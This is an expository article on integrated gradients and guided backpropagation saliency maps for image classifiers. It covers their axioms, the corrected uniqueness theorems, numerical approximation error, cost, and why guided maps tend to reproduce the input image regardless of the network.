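# Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation: how the two saliency methods work, how they fail, and why their maps change from one trained network to another

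## What a saliency map is and what can be asked of it

Guided backpropagation (2014) and integrated gradients (2017) estimate which parts of an image a neural network relied on to classify it. Each method takes a trained network and one image and produces a saliency map, or attribution map, which is an array the size of the image that scores each pixel's importance to one output of the network. A pixel's score is called its attribution. Software usually displays the array as a heatmap over the image. Developers use these maps to look for shortcuts, such as a classifier telling wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, and medical researchers use them to search scans for signs of disease that nobody has yet described.

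Judging a map is harder than producing one, because there are no known correct scores to compare it with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that infinitely many maps would fit, since there are as many unknown scores as input features and only one prediction to divide among them. Much of the evidence about the two methods therefore comes from changing something, such as the image, the network's weights or the training run, and checking whether the map changes too. The results are easy to misread. Guided backpropagation maps differ little from one trained network to another, but this doesn't show that they are reliable, because experiments have also found that they depend little on what a network has learned.

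### The classifier and its input gradient

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, and the network returns one number for each class, the logit. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Between pixels and logits lies a stack of layers, which Wang and colleagues write as

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

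Each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a vector of constants, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. In the classifiers discussed here, most of the matrices represent convolutions, in which the layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The function φ is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. For any one image, some ReLUs pass their value and others output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

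Those weights make up the input gradient, the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel. For example, a network with two input pixels might compute the logit max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). At the image (3, 1), the logit is 5 and the input gradient is (2, −1), while at (0, 1) the ReLU outputs zero and the gradient is (0, 0). Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for all pixels in a single pass from the logit back to the image. Guided backpropagation changes how this pass goes through a ReLU, and integrated gradients adds up gradients from a series of images between a reference image and the real one.

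Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradient saliency to convolutional networks, and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to other classifiers in 2010. They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. Near a given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. They scored each pixel by the gradient's largest absolute value across the three colour channels. A high score marks a pixel where a small change would move the logit a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they turned the maps into bounding boxes and entered a 2013 object localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network was trained without bounding boxes.

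Using the logit rather than the probability avoids an almost blank map when the network is very confident. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, show that the gradient of a class probability pᵢ is pᵢ(∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ), where the z are the logits. This gradient goes to zero as pᵢ approaches zero or one.

### Explaining a network and explaining a phenomenon

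People use saliency maps for two different purposes. A developer who suspects a shortcut wants to know what this particular network used. A pathologist who has trained a network to predict tumour growth from tissue images may care only about what in the tissue goes with fast growth. Woerl and colleagues separate the two aims by sorting the influences on a map into intrinsic ones, which are patterns that belong to the problem itself, and extrinsic ones, which are the architecture, the random initial weights and the order of the training batches. The pathologist would like to remove the effect of the extrinsic influences, but they matter to the developer because they helped to determine the network under inspection.

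A saliency map can describe a network accurately and still mislead about the data. Suppose two pixels have equal brightness in every image of a dataset, and two training runs produce network A, with the logit 2x₁, and network B, with the logit 2x₂. The networks give identical logits on every image in the dataset, but their input gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each gradient is correct for its own network, since changing the pixel it leaves out has no effect on that network's logit. As accounts of the data, both are misleading, because the omitted pixel is just as informative as the marked one. Averaging the two maps gives (1, 1), which marks both pixels but is not the gradient of either network.

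Real images are full of such redundancy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses Leo Breiman's term "the Rashomon effect" to mean that many equally accurate models can exist for the same data, and notes that these models may rely on different evidence even when their predictions agree. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks of the same design to validation accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1%, and found that the input gradients of individual networks sometimes marked quite different parts of the same picture.

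The same split appears in work on tabular data, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named its two sides in the title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They studied Shapley values, which use a scheme from game theory to divide a model's output among its inputs. One version breaks the correlations between inputs when it tests the model, and the other preserves them. They fitted a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The version that preserves correlations also gave importance to body mass index, because it correlates with those inputs. That is reasonable as a description of the data but wrong about the model, which never received body mass index.

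Which version did better depended on the task. For simulated loan applicants, changing the inputs that the correlation-breaking version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those the correlation-respecting version ranked highest. In a search for 40 causal genes among 1,000, the correlation-respecting version recovered more of them when the model was a sparse linear one that picks a few genes from each correlated group. But when Chen and colleagues switched to a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes, the correlation-breaking version found more of the causal genes, and in a fraction of the computing time. They class partial derivatives with the correlation-breaking approach, which makes the input gradient true to the model rather than to the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), by contrast, estimates attributions from the data and the predictions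 without access to the model, so its attributions can only be true to the data.

Researchers still use both image methods, often to study a phenomenon such as a disease. Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, trained a network on brain scans of 364 people with Parkinson's disease, grouped by whether they had apathy, impulse control disorders, both or neither. They computed guided backpropagation and integrated gradients maps, found regions where the maps differed between groups, and then measured the tissue in those regions. Eight measures of texture differed between patients with both conditions and patients with neither, but shape and cortical thickness did not differ between groups. The texture effects were small, and only 23 patients had both conditions. The tissue measurements matter because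 a difference between maps is primarily a difference in how the network responds to the scans. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, applied integrated gradients to recordings of brain activity from people with and without depression. Although they averaged over five trained networks, they warned readers not to treat the result as a definitive biomarker. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that gradient methods measure association unless one adds assumptions about how the data arose. Without such assumptions, even a map that marked everything in the data associated with a label would not show what causes it.

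Confusing the two aims also makes some test results hard to interpret. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied integrated gradients and four other methods to 11 classifiers of chest X-rays and pet photographs, and checked whether the attributions fell inside regions that people had marked. Some accurate classifiers scored close to zero for localisation precision. Such a score can't distinguish between a wrong map and a correct map of a classifier that used something outside the marked region. In the second case, the low score is a useful warning about the classifier.

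### Faithfulness and two kinds of stability

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network uses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They wrote about language models, but their distinctions carry over to images. They argue that human judgement of a map cannot measure faithfulness, because someone who knew how the network reached its answer would not need the map. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with the model's computation.

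That kind of usefulness is not guaranteed either. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether the share of attribution falling on the chest helps to detect wrong predictions, over 303,768 decisions for each of two networks. Adding this share to the network's own confidence never raised the area under the curve for error detection by more than 0.011. The paper used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, so the result does not transfer directly to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation.

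A saliency map is stable under input changes if it hardly changes when the image is altered slightly and the output stays nearly the same. A model sample is one of the many networks that the same data, design and training procedure could have produced. A map is stable across model samples if it hardly changes when one of these networks replaces another.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify two assumptions, often unstated in the literature, that lead people to treat either kind of stability as a sign of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If both hold, a map that changes while the predictions stay the same must be unfaithful.

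Networks A and B are a counterexample to the first assumption, at least if "the same predictions" means the same predictions on realistic images. Their outputs would differ on an artificial image with unequal pixels. The earlier network with the logit max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) is a counterexample to the second. At the image (0.51, 1), its logit is 0.02 and its gradient is (2, −1). At (0.49, 1), its logit is 0 and its gradient is (0, 0). The logit differs by only 0.02, yet the gradient correctly describes the network's local response at both images. A faithful map can therefore be unstable in either sense.

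Either kind of stability can occur without the other. A's input gradient is the same at every image, and so is B's, so each is perfectly stable under input changes even though the two differ from each other. If every training run instead ended in max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), the maps would be identical across runs but would still change abruptly between those two neighbouring images.

A map can be stable without being faithful to the network. For example, an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, gives the same result for every network because it uses only the image, and a slight change to the image changes the result only slightly. Its output may even look like a sensible explanation, since objects have outlines, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used it as a point of comparison for that reason. Low variation between networks is therefore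 a good sign only if there is separate evidence that the map depends on the network.

Faithfulness is probably best treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg object to refuting a method with a single counterexample, because any explanation simplifies and so every method will fail in some cases. They would instead ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or set of inputs.

### Measures of similarity and of faithfulness

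Most experiments on the two methods report one of a few numbers. One of these, Spearman's rank correlation, compares how two maps order the pixels by attribution. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Researchers compute it either on the signed attributions, whose signs show whether a pixel raises or lowers the logit, or on their absolute values, and the choice can determine the result. The maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without, because each pixel's attribution has the same size in both maps but the opposite sign. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

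SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images one small window at a time. It equals 1 when the images are identical. It detects visible structure, such as the outline of a bird, that a comparison of pixel ranks ignores. Adebayo and colleagues report both kinds of measure because no single number captures what people see as similar. A saliency map should score high on either measure when compared with the map made after adding faint noise to the image, but a high score is a warning sign when the second map comes from a network whose weights have been replaced with random ones.

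Insertion and deletion scores are meant to measure faithfulness directly. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed them as an alternative to comparing maps with human annotations, which would lower a map's score for correctly showing that a classifier recognised a car by the road beneath it. For deletion, one removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the map is good, the probability drops early, so a small area under the curve is better. For insertion, one adds pixels in the same order, and a large area is better.

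Both scores depend on what replaces a missing pixel. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the shape of the inserted region can act as evidence, and the network may classify an oval patch as a balloon. The main objection to the scores is that both procedures make the network classify images unlike those it was trained on.

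## How the two methods are computed

The input gradient measures how the output responds to small changes to the image, so it can miss a pixel that matters a great deal. For example, suppose a network has one input pixel x and the output f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although changing the pixel to black (x = 0) would drop the output from 1 to 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used this function to argue against the plain gradient and proposed integrated gradients instead.

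### Integrated gradients

The user first chooses a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for photographs, and they advise checking that the class score at the baseline is close to zero. The method then moves from the baseline to the image x along the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, the points on this line look like the same photograph at increasing brightness. The attribution of pixel i is the change in that pixel from baseline to image, multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

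IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is one output of the network. The original experiments on photographs used the probability of the highest-scoring class, but the formula works equally well for a logit. Software approximates the integral by a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

This version takes the gradient at the end of each step. Taking it at the midpoint is also common, and makes the one-pixel example easy to work by hand. With the baseline at 0, the image at x = 2 and four steps, the midpoints are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in the pixel gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

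The attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness, because both are totals of the same terms. When α increases slightly, the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times its change in value. Adding up these output changes along the whole line gives F(x) − F(x′), and grouping the same terms by pixel gives the attributions.

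Completeness makes the approximation easy to check, because the attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′), which takes only two forward passes to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of this difference, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was more strongly nonlinear. In the one-pixel example, suppose we use four steps and take the gradient at the far end of each. One of the points falls on the kink at x = 1, where software conventionally sets the slope of the ReLU to 0, so the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The attribution is then 0.5 instead of 1, which fails the check. With 100 steps it is 0.98.

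The number of steps needed varies a lot between networks. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) measured the gap for the network InceptionV3 on about 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The relative error was 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128, so even 128 steps missed the 5% target on average. By contrast, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports an error below 1% with eight steps for a classifier's response to 1,012 images of the digit 3.

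Much of the error on ImageNet arises near the dark end of the line. Swain and Singhi found that InceptionV3's gradients change fastest at about α = 0.1, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to respond to it. They used 200 images to find where the gradients change quickly, then placed more of the steps there for all images. This cut the error with 16 steps from 71% to 40%, but made almost no difference with 128 steps.

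Individual attributions can be wrong even when they pass the check. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the completeness error equals the numerical error in the integral summed over all features. Errors of opposite sign in different pixels cancel in that sum, so Swain and Singhi describe the check as a lower bound on the true error. An extreme case is the two-pixel network f(x₁) − f(x₂), with f as before, a black baseline and the image (2, 2). The output is 0 at both the baseline and the image. A single step taken at the image gives attributions of (0, 0), which pass the check perfectly, but the correct attributions are (1, −1). A safer test is to double the number of steps and see whether the map changes.

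### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments. If a map scores badly in a test that alters pixels, the fault may lie with the map, with the network, or with the unnatural images that the test creates, and they knew of no experiment that could separate the three. They therefore set out properties that any attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different outputs, that pixel receives a non-zero attribution.
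- Dummy, which the paper treats as a second part of sensitivity: a pixel on which the function does not depend receives zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions.
- Linearity: the attributions for the function aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).
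- Symmetry: if swapping two pixels never changes the output, and the two are equal in the image and equal in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.

The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance, because a function's derivative does not depend on how a network computes the function. It fails sensitivity, as the one-pixel example shows. Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid that failure by using differences over a large step instead of derivatives. However, they fail implementation invariance, because the chain rule, which lets backpropagation combine derivatives from layer to layer, does not hold for such differences. Integrated gradients has all six properties, apart from an exception at kinks described below. One of these properties, linearity, is also relevant to maps of averaged networks, discussed later.

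Implementation invariance guarantees matching maps only for networks that compute the same function. Two training runs almost always end in different functions, so the axiom does little to limit how much their maps may differ. For example, networks A and B from the previous section, with logits 2x₁ and 2x₂, are different functions even though they give the same output whenever the two pixels are equal. For the image (0.5, 0.5) and a black baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B.

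### The uniqueness theorem and its corrections

Many methods besides integrated gradients satisfy completeness. The integral can follow any path γ(α) from the baseline to the image if the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is replaced by the rate at which the path changes pixel i. Completeness still holds by the same argument, and each path defines what Sundararajan and colleagues call a path method. Different paths can give very different attributions. For F = x₁x₂, with a black baseline and the image (1, 1), the straight line gives (0.5, 0.5). Brightening the first pixel fully before changing the second gives (0, 1), because the output stays at 0 until the second pixel starts to brighten.

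The 2017 paper claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together, and that among path methods only the straight line preserves symmetry. For the first claim, it cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on how to divide the cost of a project among its participants. Integrated gradients is a rule from that field, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

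Sundararajan and colleagues proved the claim about the straight line by construction. If a path leaves the straight line, at some stage one pixel is ahead of another. They built a function that is symmetric in the two pixels but changes only during that stage, where it behaves like a product of their values. The pixel that is behind then has the larger gradient and gets more credit, which violates symmetry.

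Sundararajan and colleagues also pointed out that averages over several paths can satisfy all the axioms. Shapley values, for example, average over every order of switching the pixels from baseline to image. For min(x₁, x₂) with a black baseline and the image (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first pixel because it is the smaller one all along the line, while Shapley values assign half to each pixel. They considered the choice somewhat subjective, and preferred integrated gradients partly because it requires far less computation for images with thousands of pixels.

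Both claims are false as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that the cost never falls when someone's demand rises, and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a pixel gets brighter, so negative attributions have to be allowed, and this also allows paths that double back. For example, consider the function x₁x₂ and a path that goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), then straight to (1, 1). The attributions are (1.5, −0.5), which satisfy completeness. The second pixel's attribution is negative even though brightening that pixel never lowers the output, so no average of paths that move each pixel in only one direction could produce this result.

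To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as pixels move from their baseline values towards their values in the image. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that average over paths on which no pixel value reverses direction. They also corrected a smaller error in the 2017 paper, which had derived sensitivity from completeness. That step is valid only if unchanged pixels receive zero attribution, which is not guaranteed on a path where a pixel value reverses direction.

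The claim about the straight line fails because the symmetry axiom applies only to pixels that are equal in both the image and the baseline. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) constructed a path that is straight for such pixels and curved for others. They acknowledge that the path is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line because of it. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a method intended for practical use and unrelated to guided backpropagation, also provably preserves symmetry while adapting its path to the network.

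Lerma and Lucas also tightened the conditions for completeness. The original proof required only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Completeness also requires the function to have a bounded rate of change and a derivative at almost every point of the path. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs entirely along a kink in max(x₁, x₂), so integrated gradients is undefined there. Software will still return attributions, but they depend on how the network computes the function. Computing it as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives (0, 1), and computing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives (1, 0). Implementation invariance therefore fails here, although an exact case like this is unlikely to arise in practice.

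Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, put the uniqueness of integrated gradients on a sound footing. They gave four sets of axioms, each of which leaves it as the only method:

- Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, it is the only one that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, leaves the attributions alone. It forces the path to have the same shape for every image, which rules out the construction of Lerma and Lucas.
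- Among attribution methods in general, it is the only one that satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the pixels, and the baseline is zero, each pixel receives credit in proportion to its value.
- It is also the only one that satisfies linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity means that if one pixel's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between baseline and image, so is its attribution per unit of change. The comparison may involve two different functions. For networks with ReLUs, the theorem needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of the axiom that does not rely on derivatives.
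- For smooth functions that a power series can represent, it is the only method that divides a product according to its exponents and behaves continuously as one approximates the function by polynomials. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, the first input receives 100/101 of the credit. Shapley values would split it equally.

How much this favours integrated gradients depends on whether one wants these properties. In the version published in 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality makes more obvious sense for investors sharing a return than for inputs to a network, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. Sarpong and Commey add that agreement among several characterisations strengthens the case for integrated gradients within its family, but that the method still depends on assumptions. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves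 uniqueness once the path is fixed, but it also relies on an assumption, that a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's gradient along the path, multiplied by the rate at which the path changes the feature. Someone who doubts that gradients should be added up along a path would not accept this. None of the theorems specifies which baseline to use.

### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues wanted to see what the higher layers of their image classifiers had learned, rather than to explain classifications. They had built these classifiers without max-pooling, a common type of layer that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The existing tool, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's deconvolution network, or deconvnet, starts from one neuron, sets the others in its layer to zero, and works back down to the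 pixels to reconstruct the pattern that excites the neuron. To go back through a max-pooling layer, it needs the "switches", which are the positions of the largest values for the given image.

The new network had no max-pooling and so no switches. The deconvnet still produced clear patterns for its first three layers, but not for the higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues explained that a neuron in a high layer responds to many different-looking images, so there is no single pattern to reconstruct unless one specifies an image. Ordinary backpropagation depends on the image because it blocks the signal at every ReLU that the image left inactive. Springenberg and colleagues combined this rule with the deconvnet's, which ignores the forward pass and blocks negative signals.

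Let z be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and R the backward signal that reaches it from the layer above. The three methods differ in when they pass R on and when they replace it by zero:

| Method | Passes R on when | z = 2, R = 3 | z = 2, R = −3 | z = −2, R = 3 | z = −2, R = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
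| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation multiplies the signal by a convolutional layer's weights, as ordinary backpropagation does. To compute a saliency map for a class, one starts with a signal of 1 at that class's logit and applies the guided rule at each ReLU on the way back to the input. No negative signal gets past a ReLU, but the map can still contain negative attributions because the signal passes through the first layer's weights before it reaches the pixels.

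A negative signal at a neuron means that more activity there would lower the output under study. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what excites a neuron, so they dropped these signals. They acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient. The guided map therefore need not be the derivative of any single function of the pixels, and its attributions need not add up to any particular quantity.

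Their evidence for the method was visual. For neurons in two intermediate layers, they showed guided maps of the ten image patches that excited each neuron most. For the highest layers, they compared guided backpropagation with the plain gradient and the deconvnet. To make the comparison fair, they added max-pooling to the trained network, which gave the deconvnet switches to use. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Since adding max-pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling, and the guided maps were again cleaner. These comparisons show that the maps are sharp, but they did not test whether the marked pixels were the ones the network relied on.

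Later users also valued guided backpropagation for its sharp maps. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on VGG-16 and judged the guided maps the sharpest. They then computed guided maps of two photographs for four networks with error rates between 23.4 and 41.8%, and noticed that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. They suggested that such maps could help explain why some networks perform better. But the networks also differed in design, and two photographs are too few to tell whether the sharper focus came from that or from what the networks had learned.

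Springenberg and colleagues defined the rule only for ReLUs. Their paper also describes a network with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of each negative value, but it shows no guided maps for that network. Other activation functions, such as the GELU used in most vision transformers, are smooth curves with no clear boundary between active and inactive. One could extend the rule by blocking negative signals at every activation, but that would be a new method, and its maps might behave differently. Software that changes the backward pass only at ReLUs will, in a network without them, return the plain input gradient labeled as guided backpropagation. Anyone interpreting guided maps of a vision transformer, such as the brain-scan maps of Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues, therefore needs to know which activations the network had and how the software handled them. Integrated gradients avoids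 this problem because it needs only ordinary gradients.

### One function, both methods

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how far the two methods can diverge. The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at the output, and the minus sign in front of the ReLU turns it into −1. Guided backpropagation blocks this negative signal at the ReLU for every x. The plain gradient lets it through when x is below 1, and the minus sign inside the ReLU then turns it back into 1.

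| Method | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |

At x = 0.5, the gradient is 1 all the way from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which again equals the rise in the output. Guided backpropagation gives 0 in both columns, although the pixel is the only input and raises the output from 0 to 0.5 or 1. The plain gradient has the same failure of sensitivity at x = 2, where it is also 0, but at x = 0.5 it is 1.

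The result also depends on how the function is written. For every x, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x − ReLU(x − 1). In the second form, the signal can also travel from the output to the pixel without passing through a ReLU, as it can through the skip connections in many modern networks. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal of −1 at the ReLU but not the signal of 1 on the direct route, so the attribution is now 1 for every x. The plain gradient and integrated gradients are the same for both forms, except that the gradient is undefined at the kink. Guided backpropagation therefore lacks implementation invariance as well as sensitivity.

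In a network with several input pixels, guided backpropagation misses evidence against a class. Sundararajan and colleagues used the function ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), in which the second pixel can only lower the output. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and it would be 2 if the second pixel were black. The plain gradient is (1, −1), and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives (1.5, −0.5). Guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), and it assigns 0 to the second pixel for every image. This omission may be acceptable for seeing what excites a neuron, but it is serious for explaining why a classifier's score for a class was low.

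### Cost

Guided backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass per map, the same as the plain gradient. Integrated gradients needs one of each for every step, and the original advice is to use 20 to 300 steps. A graphics processor can handle many steps at once, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. For networks made entirely of linear pieces, one can compute the integral exactly by finding every point along the line where the gradient changes, but Swain and Singhi put the number of gradients needed at about 14,000 per image for large models.

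The amount of computation rises again if one repeats the calculation for several baselines. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a language model, used 128 reference inputs with 512 gradient evaluations for most of them and 2,048 for five, a total of 73,216. Studies of how maps vary between networks also multiply the computation. Maps of 1,000 images for each of 30 networks take 30,000 backward passes with guided backpropagation, and 3 million with integrated gradients at 100 steps. Using fewer steps would save time, but the resulting numerical errors could be mistaken for real differences between the networks.

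## What follows from the backward rule of guided backpropagation

The plain gradient adds up positive and negative contributions from many neurons, many of which cancel. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals at every ReLU, so positive contributions that would have cancelled stay in the map. As a result, two networks that compute the same function can get different maps, and the maps tend to look like the input image and hardly depend on the chosen class.

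### One function, two maps

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), guided backpropagation gives 0 at every x. Now consider a second network:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The two functions are equal for every x, since both return x up to 1 and stay at 1 after that. At x = 0.5, only the first ReLU in g is active. It receives a signal of 1 and passes it on, so the attribution is 1. At x = 2, the first and third ReLUs are active. The plain gradient sums 1 from the first and −1 from the third to get 0, which is correct because the output is flat there. The guided rule blocks the −1 and returns 1.

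| Method | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, f or g | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation, f | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation, g | 1 | 1 |

Like f, g is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Every path from pixel to output passes through a ReLU, unlike in the rewritten form x − ReLU(x − 1). A single architecture with three hidden neurons and a constant at the output can implement either f or g, depending on its weights. Sundararajan and colleagues had this situation in mind when they asked for implementation invariance. If an architecture has more weights than the function needs, training may end at either of two settings that compute the same function, and they saw no reason for the attributions to differ. However, they did not apply this axiom to guided backpropagation.

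We can construct further examples by adding two hidden neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights to any network. The function stays the same, but whenever the two neurons are active, the guided map keeps the positive contribution and drops the negative one. For example, ReLU(x₁) + 5 ReLU(x₂) − 5 ReLU(x₂) does not depend on x₂. At the image (1, 1) its gradient is (1, 0), but its guided map is (1, 5), so the method violates the dummy axiom too. Training is unlikely to produce exact pairs like this, but a wide layer contains many contributions that nearly cancel, and in a network with random weights almost all of them do.

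### Why a random network returns the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, started from the observation that guided maps look much cleaner than plain gradients but barely change with the class. They analysed a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the logits. The logit of class k is

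fₖ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ is the i-th of N filters, and Vᵢⱼₖ is the output weight that connects this filter and patch to class k. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

To find the guided map, look at one patch. A filter contributes only if it was active, meaning wᵢ · yⱼ > 0, and only if its output weight is positive. Its contribution is max(0, Vᵢⱼₖ) wᵢ, and the map adds these up and puts the result back where the patch was. The active filters all point to the same side as the patch, at an angle of less than 90° to it. Their sideways components cancel on average, which leaves a vector along the patch:

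mean of wᵢ, counted as zero when inactive = (c/√(2π)) × yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

The output weights are independent of the filters, and the mean of max(0, V) is also c/√(2π). With many filters, the sum for the patch therefore approaches N × (c²/2π) × yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖, a scaled copy of the patch. The overlapping copies reassemble the image. The plain gradient uses V instead of max(0, V), and V has mean zero, so the copy disappears and only noise is left.

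A toy case with two-pixel patches shows the cancellation. Let the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each occurring twice, once with an output weight of 1 and once with −1. The patch (1, 0) activates both copies of the two filters that begin with 1. The plain gradient is (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0), while the guided map is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), twice the patch. For another class with all the output weights reversed, the guided map is again (2, 0). The same thing happens in the random network, because the mean of max(0, V) is the same for every class.

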